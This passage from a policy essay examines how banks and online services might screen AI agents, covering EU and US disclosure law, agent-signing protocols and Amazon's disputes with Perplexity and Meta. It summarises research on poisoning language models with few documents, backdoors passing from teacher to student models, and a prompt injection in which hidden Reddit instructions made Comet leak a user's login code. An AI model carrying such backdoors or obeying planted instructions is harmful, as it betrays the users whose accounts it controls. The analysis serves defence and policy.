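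They then gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured how much less predictable the trigger made the text. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were about 420,000 of the 260 billion word fragments in the training data, or 0.00016 percent.

The same pattern held when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the models kept refusing, and their general abilities barely changed.

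An ordinary test would not find such a backdoor because the testers would not know the trigger. A bill of materials wouldn't help either. If an attacker's 250 documents were spread over 250 websites, the developer could honestly list every website and still not know that anything was wrong.

The experiment has limits that matter for the bookkeeper's agent. Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than paying an attacker's account, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex backdoors need more documents, or whether a backdoor planted at this stage survives the post-training that commercial models get. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small compared with current frontier models, so applying the constant number of documents to those models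 is an extrapolation.

Backdoors can also pass between models. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student with the same base model on number sequences from the teacher. The sequences contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. A developer could therefore check every line of its training data and still acquire part of a backdoor from the model that generated it.

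### Refusal or a new test

These findings give a bank reason to suspect an agent, but they rarely show that it is unsafe. Whether the suspicion justifies refusing the agent depends on how likely the problem is and whether a test could find it.

Take the illustrative figures from the hijacking calculation, where a request is worth $0.50 to the bank, a good agent costs it $0.10 per request in expected losses and a bad one costs $1.20. The bank learns something worrying about an agent's training and puts the chance that the agent is bad at *r*. Suppose a test that would settle the matter costs $2,000 and the bank expects 100,000 requests, so the test adds $0.02 to each. The bank's expected gain per request is then:

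- if it accepts the agent untested, 0.40 − 1.10*r*;
- if it tests the agent and accepts it only if it passes, 0.40 × (1 − *r*) − 0.02;
- if it refuses the agent, 0.

The bank should accept without a test if *r* is below about 3 percent, refuse without a test if *r* is above 95 percent, and test otherwise. Facts about training will seldom raise *r* above 95 percent. Even deliberate training on insecure code produced consistent misalignment in only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models.

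If the test cannot find the problem, as with a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, testing wastes $0.02, and the bank should refuse if *r* is above 0.40 ÷ 1.10, or about 36 percent. Souly and colleagues showed that poisoning may take little effort, but they did not measure how many commercial models contain a backdoor, so a bank has little basis for such a high estimate about any particular agent. A worried bank can lower the payment limit, which reduces the loss whether or not the agent has a backdoor.

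Tests can fail in less extreme cases too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a finding that three methods developers use against misalignment reduced it but also made some of it appear only in response to triggers, including harmless-looking prompts. A bank that retested such an agent with standard questions could find no misalignment, while its customers could still encounter it.

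Some facts do justify refusal, at least for a time:

| What the bank learns | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The base is a different company's model | Test the agent as usual |
| The base has changed since the last test | Treat the old result as expired and lower the limits until a new test |
| The developer trained the agent on outputs of a model with a known fault | Test for that fault, first of all if the two models share a base |
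| Researchers have found a working backdoor in this version of the base | Refuse until the deployer replaces the model or shows that the backdoor is gone |
| The deployer named the wrong base on purpose | Refuse, or stop relying on anything the deployer reports about itself |

Cursor's case does not belong in the last row, because the company omitted its base model but did not name a false one. A code host might still reasonably give less weight to Cursor's own test results. The omission would have broken a rule that required a complete list of ancestor models.

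### Trade secrets and private checks

Developers have several reasons to withhold this information. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Data and training methods are expensive to develop, and a detailed description could help a rival copy them. Cursor may consider even the name of its base model sensitive, since it sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both.

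Legal exposure is another reason developers may not disclose whose outputs they trained on. Musk's admission about xAI's training became one of OpenAI's grounds for ending a contract with a different part of his business, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to reveal nothing.

There is also a security argument against publishing a list of the websites a developer collects from, because it would show an attacker where to plant 250 documents. But attackers can already guess many of these sources. Souly and colleagues argue that publicity about poisoning mostly helps defenders, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards.

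Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find problems. Nief and colleagues studied open-weight models because OpenAI does not give details of how it fine-tunes models for its customers. Schreiber and Goldstein could not test early stopping on GPT-4o because they had no access to its intermediate versions. They used a lower training speed instead, which removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment.

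The usual reply to the secrecy argument is that a third party could check the records in private and publish only its conclusion. OpenAI partly accepted this in 2023, when it planned to give some outside parties more details about GPT-4. For Composer 2, an auditor could have compared the starting model's hash with that of Moonshot's published files, read the list of teacher models, and run security tests on the final version. The auditor could then have certified that Cursor had told it which base model it used and that it ran the tests after the last round of training.

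An auditor with access to the model's internals could check more than a bank could. Wang and colleagues split models' internal activity into millions of features and found one, which they call the "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. In some cases, this feature showed that training was going wrong before the model's answers did. A check like this might catch misalignment that a short list of questions would miss, but the researchers tried it only on their own models, and it would not necessarily reveal a backdoor.

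Even in a private check, an auditor could confirm that a list of datasets matches the files the developer hands over, but not that the developer used no others. The auditor would also have to repeat the check after each round of training, which could be expensive for a company that updates its models every few weeks. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent card should include more information for riskier activities, and checks on the base model and training data could likewise be stricter for them. A bank might ask for a private audit of agents that move large sums and accept the developer's own statement of the base model for agents that only read balances.

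The main benefit of knowing the base model is seeing which agents share it, and confidentiality also prevents this. An auditor could partly solve the problem by giving each base a code, so that Composer 2 and every other agent built on Kimi K2.5 were labelled, say, "base 417". A bank could then cap the total for base 417 without knowing the model's name, and the auditor could warn every affected bank if somebody found a flaw in it. The code would not stay anonymous for long if users kept finding references to Kimi in the product.

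## The EU's model documentation form, and who may read it

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, already requires developers who offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to write down much of what a private auditor would ask for. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The base models behind most agents are general-purpose models. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form for them to fill in.

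This form is probably the closest thing in current law to the 2024 agent card. It describes a model, so it does not cover the scaffold, tools and permissions that a deployer adds.

### What the form contains

The form's three groups of readers are the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules. Downstream providers are companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The bookkeeper's deployer would be one if it built its agent on another firm's model.

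Developers should give downstream providers their share of the information without being asked. Officials get theirs only on request, and only the items they strictly need for a task under the Act.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has these fields for the four things that the 2024 proposal wanted to know about the underlying system:

| Entry on the 2024 card | Fields in the form | Officials | Downstream providers |
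|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | None | – | – |
| Incidents | None | – | – |
| Dependencies | Models that this one modifies or fine-tunes, with versions | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Types of data, broad sources, and how the developer cleaned it | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Training steps and the reasons for design choices | Yes | No |
| Training | How the developer obtained and selected data, including the models that generated synthetic data | Yes | No |
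| Training | Amount of data, computing power, time and energy | Yes | No |

Officials receive different levels of detail. For computing power, the AI Office gets a figure to two significant digits, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude.

The form has no field for evaluations, which is surprising because *Article 53* of the Act requires developers to document the results of the model's evaluation. The Act's annexes partly explain the omission. Annex XI lists what the technical documentation must contain, and Annex XII lists what downstream providers must receive. The form covers Annex XII and the first section of Annex XI, which applies to every general-purpose model. The second section of Annex XI, on evaluation results and adversarial testing, applies only to models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that they include any model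 trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers can use a separate chapter of the code, on safety and security, and they report to the AI Office.

A deployer could therefore receive everything on the Annex XII list without seeing any test results. The deployer can ask for more if it needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and a developer that has signed the code must normally answer within 14 days. The bookkeeper's deployer could reasonably argue that a weakness to planted instructions is such a limitation. But the developer may withhold trade secrets, and the transparency chapter does not require it to run new tests.

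The dependencies field is more useful. Cursor might have had to list Kimi K2.5 there, depending on whether the Act treats Cursor as the developer of a new model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes the developer of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. By Cursor's account, its own training used about three times as much computing power as the original, far above that threshold. But only officials and companies that build Composer 2 into their own products would have had access to the entry, so a code host that receives Composer 2's contributions could not have read it.

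The field also covers only models that a developer has modified or fine-tuned. A teacher model belongs in the field on how the developer obtained its data. Downstream providers do not see that field, only a ticked box for synthetic data, so they could not use the form to trace a trait a model picked up from its teacher.

Two other fields would interest a bank. In one, which goes to all three groups, the developer describes the kinds of system the model is, or is not, suitable for. If a developer wrote that nobody should build the model into software that makes payments on its own, a bank would have good reason to refuse a payment agent built on it. The other field holds evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash of its files, and goes only to officials.

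Some models may have no form, because the duty to document does not apply to models under a free and open-source licence that meets certain conditions, unless they pose systemic risk. A deployer that downloads a smaller open model might therefore be able to pass on only what the developer chose to publish.

### Does receiving a request give a bank any rights?

The Act gives the Annex XII information to companies "who intend to integrate the general-purpose AI model into their AI systems", and the heading of the European Commission's *Annex XII* has the same condition. The bank that receives the bookkeeper's payment request runs a transfer service and does not integrate the model, which runs on somebody else's computers. On a plain reading, the bank has no right to the information, and neither does a shop, an airline or a code host.

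*Annex XII* also covers how the model interacts with hardware or software that is not part of it, which presumably includes a bank's transfer service. This item concerns the content of the documentation and does not add the bank or anyone else to the list of people who can ask for it.

A bank could also qualify incidentally, because building its own customer-service assistant on a model would make it a downstream provider of that model. Most widely used agents run on one of three families of models, so a bank that had built products on all three might hold documents on the models behind most of the agents that contact it. It would still not know which model was behind a particular request. It could ask the developer extra questions only about its own product, and the Act's confidentiality rules might prevent it from using the answers to screen other companies' agents.

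A contract is the more practical route. The bank could require the deployer to hand over its part of the form as a condition of access. The Act requires information obtained under Article 53 to be kept confidential, so the deployer would probably need the developer's permission to share anything not already public. The developer could agree, and the code encourages developers to consider publishing some or all of the documentation.

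There is a case for giving tool providers a legal right to the documents instead. The bank may bear the loss when an agent goes wrong, and a small service has little power to negotiate with a large deployer. But almost any website can receive a request from an agent. If every site could ask for the documents, they would hardly be confidential, and it would be simpler to require publication. Limiting the right to regulated payment firms would avoid this problem but would leave out the code hosts and shops.

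### The public summary and the first enforcement

Under *Article 53*, developers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The open-source exemption does not cover this duty. The Commission's template for the summary includes the names of any models on the market that generated synthetic training data. The summary does not include test results, but a bank might find the name of a teacher model there, which downstream providers do not get from the form.

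*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act otherwise requires little public disclosure from model developers.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros.

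The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. A year after the duty first applied, a bank looking for those summaries would have found none. The other set, sent to companies the Commission did not name, covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release.

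### Incident reports that only officials see

Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. These reports are not public, and even the Office has had trouble getting a complete picture from them. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and which models were involved.

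Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If the regulator, which has a legal right to these reports, cannot count the incidents for each model, a bank is unlikely to be able to do so from public sources.

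Two American states have similar laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover only developers of the most advanced models and impose the heaviest duties on the largest companies.

| Law | Public | Officials only |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Serious incident reports; most of the training details in the form |
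| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each new model, which for the largest developers includes summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours of the developer's determining that one occurred |

Unlike the EU's law, California's requires the largest developers to publish something about their test results. The tests concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, so a developer could comply without measuring how often its model follows instructions hidden in an invoice.

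The incident rules have a similarly high threshold. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly involves death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk, but also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A hijacked agent that paid 500 dollars to a thief would not qualify. The bank also could not read the reports that developers do file, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027, California's emergency services office is to publish an anonymised annual summary, which would be too general for a decision about any one agent.

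In New York, the reports will go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The department might therefore know about an incident that affects those banks and would be well placed to warn them. But the law is mainly meant to oversee developers, so banks cannot count on a warning.

### What developers publish in practice

Since the law gives a bank so little information, the bank depends mostly on what companies volunteer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what was publicly available about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, from its price to the tools the agent can use. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

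The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety and evaluation, or 56 percent. For the other 1,110 fields, the share was about 8 percent, so companies describe their products fairly well except on safety. Agents for businesses had the largest gaps, with 66 percent of safety fields empty, compared with 44 percent for chat assistants.

A bank that wanted to screen agents using public documents would run into trouble quickly:

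- 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results.
- Only 3 had documented testing by a third party.
- Only 4 had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other companies published documents about the base model or nothing.
- 9 had published scores on capability benchmarks, and the researchers note that the same agents often lacked safety results.

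A rule that required published results from a third party would have excluded at least 23 of the 30 agents in the index, because the researchers found no information about such testing for those 23. Exclusion would be weak evidence that an agent is unsafe, since companies may keep their test results private and the researchers did not test any agents themselves. HubSpot, for example, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but did not publish the method or the results. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, so it may not represent specialised payment agents.

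An earlier edition of the index, based on agents from 2024, covered more systems in less depth. Some came from academic research groups, and a high share of those groups replied to the researchers. The researchers see the same lack of safety information in both editions, but comparing the percentages is unwise because the methods differ.

The base models are not much better documented. Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the average was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2024 average was 58, but the researchers replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators, so the drop does not necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. Some did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

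Seven of the 13 developers disclosed which other models theirs depended on. OpenAI and Google were among the six that did not. This makes inherited faults harder to trace, because nearly all the agents in the other index run on models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Twelve developers published capability results at release, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) did the same for risks. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could help customers sue. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

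One of the index's leads, Rishi Bommasani, was also vice-chair of the group that wrote the code's transparency chapter, so the index and the form probably share some assumptions about which facts are worth recording. For instance, neither has a separate item for resistance to hijacking.

### Documents that go out of date

Wan and colleagues scored OpenAI and Anthropic on their flagship models as of May 2025, o3 and Claude 4. By July 2026, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who used the index to judge an agent in 2026 would probably have been reading about a model the agent no longer used.

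The EU's code is meant to prevent this with its own documents. Developers who sign it must update the form when the information changes, including for a new version of the same model, and keep old forms for ten years after the model goes on the market. The form has a date and a document version number at the top. All 13 developers in the transparency index publish a log of changes to their models, but at least six, including Amazon, Meta and DeepSeek, had no public protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Without one, a deployer may have trouble telling whether it is still using the version a document describes.

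Even a short delay matters if models change often. If a developer released a new version every 30 days and updated its documents 10 days later, a third of requests would arrive while the documents still described the previous version. With 100,000 requests a month, the bank would rely on an outdated document for about 33,000 of them. If the new version were easier to hijack than the old one, an attacker would have the best chance of success during those 10 days.

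A bank might want to treat a document as expired when the model changes, but it could not detect the change from the request, which does not include the model's version. The deployer could add the version to each request, but the bank could not use the form to check it.

Changes to the scaffold are harder to follow, because no one has to update the form when a deployer gives its agent a new tool or connects it to an open inbox. Usually only the deployer knows about these changes. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers, since much of an agent's risky behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions. The deployer could record the model version and scaffold settings with each payment, as Ezell and colleagues recommend for incident investigations. Then, if the bookkeeper's agent paid a thief in March and the bank found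 out in June, an investigator could at least match the payment with the form current in March.

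## Web Bot Auth and Amazon's refusals: how services screen agents today

A bank that cannot get documents about a model can still find out which company is sending the request. Several protocols now make this possible, including Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard under which an agent's deployer signs the agent's web requests. Companies have also begun to go to court over agents that do not identify themselves.

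### How a signed request works

If the bookkeeper's deployer adopted Web Bot Auth, a payment request would go roughly like this:

1. The deployer creates a private key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a fixed location on its own website.
2. When the agent contacts the bank, the deployer's software adds a header called Signature-Agent, which points to the directory. It also adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a label for the key.
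3. The software signs these details and the bank's web address with the private key.
4. The bank's software follows the header to the directory, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
5. If the signature is valid and has not expired, the bank knows that the request comes from someone who holds that website's private key. It can then apply whatever rule it has for that deployer.

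IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) defines the header and the directory's format and location. Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, wrote in an earlier draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, that the goal was to let servers verify the identity of automated clients.

The signature protects only the parts of the request that the deployer signs. If the deployer signs the bank's address but not the payment instruction, someone who intercepts the request could change the amount without invalidating the signature. The bank can prevent this by requiring the deployer to sign a hash of the instruction too.

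A valid signature from an unknown website also gives the bank little reason to trust the agent, because anyone can buy a web address for a few dollars and publish a key. The bank needs some history with the deployer, or a list from someone it trusts. Since a deployer can use one key for all its customers, the signature may not distinguish the bookkeeper's instance from the one connected to an open inbox.

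Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. The IETF develops the internet's core technical standards, and its *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) dates the first working-group version to 1 September 2026. The group has therefore agreed to develop the text, which may still change a good deal.

Companies are using Web Bot Auth anyway. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests, and Amazon's cloud division offers signing to customers who run agents in its hosted browser. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, prefers that agents identify themselves with Web Bot Auth. According to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*, Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries and receives around 50 applications a week. Some of those entries may not use Web Bot Auth, since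 the directory can include bots that identify themselves in other ways.

### What the protocols tell a service

Other protocols add information about the user or the payment. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature to help shops recognise agents that come to buy. A2A, a protocol Google created for communication between agents, has a file called the A2A Agent Card, in which an agent's deployer describes what the agent can do and how to connect to it.

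In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential, proposed a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation. To explain the problem, Cloudflare describes a fictional personal assistant, Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses her to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can respond only by banning Ezra, which locks out the other three. A website has the same problem when thousands of people use one company's agent.

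The framework has four levels of user identification, and a website would choose a level according to the risk:

- With no identification, the site can judge only the agent.
- With session identification, the site can tie the requests in one session to one instance and block that instance alone.
- With account identification, a stable identifier connects a user's requests across sessions.
- With unique identification, a third party such as a government or World ID vouches for the person, and the identifier stays the same everywhere.

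A website would report abusive users to the deployer, which would have to act on the reports.

| Protocol | Deployer | User | Authorisation | Base model, test results or incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The website that publishes the key | No | No | No |
| A2A Agent Card | The organisation's name, with an optional signature | No | The login methods that the agent accepts | No |
| Model Context Protocol, client information | Only a program name and version | No, but a separate login can identify the account | No, but a separate login can limit permissions | No |
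| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, signed | Details that help a shop recognise its customer | Whether the agent is browsing or buying, and payment details | No |
| Trusted Agent Delegation | Yes, building on Web Bot Auth | One of the four levels | Left to other protocols | Only websites' reports of abusive users |

None of these protocols has a standard field for the base model. The A2A Agent Card sounds closest to the agent card in the 2024 proposal, but it mainly describes an agent that other programs want to contact. A bank would read it before sending that agent a task, but the bookkeeper's agent would not normally attach it to a payment.

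A deployer could add the missing information using A2A's extensions, or, with Web Bot Auth, by signing an extra header that gives the base model's name and a link to test results. The bank would still have to take the deployer's word for it. It would also need software that can read the extra header, and companies have little reason to write such software until deployers send the information.

### The case for checking only identity and authorisation

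The protocols' designers may have been right to leave the model out. A bank has its own customers to look after, and judging models is difficult even for CAISI. The deployer is much better placed to judge the model because it knows which one it uses, what the agent reads and which filters it has added. On this view, the bank only needs to know whom to hold responsible and what the customer allowed.

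Liability could then give the deployer a reason to choose a safe model. In the earlier illustrative calculation, the weaker agent cost the bank $1.20 per request and the stronger one $0.10. If the deployer has to reimburse 90 percent of the losses, the bank's share with the weaker agent falls to $0.12, so a request worth $0.50 is profitable for the bank again. The deployer pays $1.08 per request with the weaker agent and $0.09 with the stronger one, so it could save $99,000 over 100,000 requests by switching. It would have this incentive even if the bank read no test reports.

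Identity also remains useful when a deployer changes its model. Earlier test results no longer apply, but a bank that has dealt with the deployer for three years can still use that record. The bank can also learn from repeated dealings with a particular user. Relying on identity lets the deployer keep its choice of model secret, which would suit companies like Cursor.

The public seems to expect this kind of accountability. In a poll of 2,026 American adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON, cited by Biometric Update, 65 percent would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud. According to the article, the website now absorbs most of the cost.

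Signatures and contracts don't stop the doctored invoice, however, because the bookkeeper's own agent sends the payment. In August 2025, the browser company Brave demonstrated an attack of this kind on Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address, fetched a one-time login code from the user's email and posted both as a reply, using accounts the user had chosen to open in Comet.

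More precise authorisation would help. If the bookkeeper authorises a payment of up to 500 dollars to a particular account, and the bank can check this, a payment to the thief's account fails. If she authorises the agent to "pay the invoices in this folder", the payment goes through, because the planted line is in one of the invoices. Precise instructions are safer but less convenient. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity doubt that tight permissions will be enough, because agents typically ask for broad permissions and consumers may prefer an agent without limits.

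Liability also offers limited protection, because one attack can work on many instances of an agent at once. Suppose a deployer has $1 million in reserve and an attacker takes $2,000 from each of 2,000 customers. The losses come to $4 million, so the deployer can cover at most a quarter of them, and knowing the deployer's name does not help the bank recover the rest.

Identity and authorisation therefore seem the right minimum for almost any agent that acts on a customer's account, and they may be enough for small payments. Evidence about the model is more valuable when payments are larger or when the deployer could not cover the losses from a widespread attack. In those cases, the bank can ask for evidence under its contract with the deployer, whose identity it needs to know anyway.

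### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon has gone further than most services in refusing agents, and its disputes have been about identity and permission. The longest is with Perplexity, whose Comet assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place an order for them.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products did not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to include a line of text in its requests that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

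In a public statement on Comet, Amazon argued that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as it said food delivery apps and online travel agencies do. It also complained that Comet provided a "significantly degraded" shopping experience. Perplexity claimed instead that Amazon was more interested in showing customers advertisements and "confusing offers" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

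| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily bars Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems |
| 4 August 2026 | The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturns the ban |
| 10 September 2026 | The Ninth Circuit leaves that ruling in place after Amazon asks the full court to reconsider |
| 21 September 2026 | Amazon files an amended complaint |
| 1 December 2026 | Law360 reports that a judge has trimmed the amended complaint but let some claims proceed |

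The March ruling relied on *Power Ventures*, an older case in which a company kept using Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Judge Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. She cited its continued access after Amazon demanded in writing that it stop, and the private user data sent to Perplexity's servers. She ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

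In August, the appeals court decided that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the anti-hacking law applies to people and companies that gain access without authorisation. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and reasoned that the users had accessed Amazon through their own computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose users to criminal liability for using agents.

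The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including under tort law, and noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A service in the court's territory can therefore forbid agents by contract and block them with software, but it will have more trouble using the anti-hacking law against a company whose agent runs on the user's own computer.

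Where an agent runs may become important, because if a deployer runs it on its own servers, as the bookkeeper's deployer does, a court might decide that the deployer is the one gaining access. The Ninth Circuit has not settled that question. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads can go ahead.

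None of the reported arguments are about the model behind the assistant. Amazon came closest in its request for the rehearing, where it called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. Its lawsuit also claimed that Perplexity's system posed security risks. But Amazon's main demand was that Perplexity identify the agent and stay out, and a better result on a hijacking test would not have met that demand.

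### Amazon and Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, on 8 September 2026. It can shop, send emails and fill in forms, and it pays with a single-use card number from a Stripe service. Amazon began blocking it on 20 September. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a warning that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon had asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta had declined.

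Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, first reported the block and summarised Amazon's concerns as security, privacy and transparency. Later coverage gives more detail:

| Amazon's complaint | Meta's position |
|---|---|
| Meta never told Amazon that Muse would use the store | No public answer at the time |
| Muse does not identify itself while browsing | No public answer at the time |
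| Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details | Login details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them |
| Muse collects data from customers' accounts | Muse runs on a secure virtual machine, and a monitoring agent called Sentinel approves anything it sends online |
| Muse bypasses Amazon's personalised pages, so customers see less relevant products | No public answer at the time |

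Meta made its statements about security when it launched Muse, before Amazon blocked it, so they are not direct replies to Amazon. According to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*, Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their requests. Another program could copy that text, but a Web Bot Auth signature would be harder to fake.

Amazon's stated reasons for blocking Meta's shopping agent did not concern the base model. Nobody reported that Amazon had tested Muse for hijacking or asked Meta for test results, and most of the complaints would apply equally to an agent built on any other model. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI, which have their own models. The security complaints are about how Meta's scaffold handles passwords and account data,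 so documentation of the base model would not address them.

Money seems to have played a part in Amazon's refusal. UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*, relaying a report in Fortune, describes talks in November about letting Muse back in, with search results and advertising among the main issues. Amazon's advertising business brings in $68.6 billion, nearly 10 percent of its revenue, and an agent could take shoppers past the advertisements. Tyagi's *Amazon, Meta Reportedly Discuss Restoring Muse Shopping Bot Access* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said outside agents might get access if there was a "fair exchange of value". More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October, so Amazon was turning away many possible customers.

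These reports come from unnamed people and do not show that the security complaints were insincere, since a shop can reasonably worry about both stored passwords and lost advertising. But if a payment or a share of advertising revenue would restore Muse's access, security was not the only obstacle.

### Gating as a way to keep out rivals

Amazon sells its own shopping agents, so it has a reason to find fault with competing ones. It does claim to follow the rule it wants others to follow. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, the company says its external shopping feature identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

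Requirements about the model could make it easier for a large shop to exclude rival agents. The shop could demand a test that its own agent passes and a rival's does not, or keep the pass mark secret. The Ninth Circuit took the effect on competition and choice seriously. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes its view that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and the open-source AI group EleutherAI joined a brief supporting Perplexity, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed another.

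Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, thinks websites need to be able to keep out hostile traffic but expects them to claim more of this power than they need. He also warns that if websites use contracts to put up more barriers, ordinary people could face legal trouble for visiting a site without checking its terms.

A service could reduce the suspicion that its security requirement is an excuse to refuse rivals by limiting the requirement to risky actions, publishing the test and the pass mark, and applying both to its own agent. Amazon might let any agent view product pages, require a signature at checkout, and ask for hijacking test results only from agents that read order histories or spend large sums. A rival could then at least show that it met the standard. This would not help an agent that a shop wanted to refuse for commercial reasons, because a shop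 that can refuse anyone does not need a security standard as an excuse.

Blanket refusals also discourage deployers from identifying their agents. Suppose a shop blocks every agent that signs its requests, and its software catches 60 percent of those that don't. An unsigned agent gets in 40 percent of the time and a signed one never does. Ignoring legal risk, deployers have reason to sign only if the shop lets in signed agents more than 40 percent of the time. This incentive makes Perplexity's refusal to label Comet easy to understand. Bryan Becker of Cloudflare similarly argues for giving well-behaved agents more access, because otherwise users will switch to an agent that ignores the rules.

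### People who run their own agents

Some people run agents on their own computers, often with open-weight models, because they want privacy or cannot afford a subscription. A rule that requires an approved deployer shuts them out even if their agents are safe.

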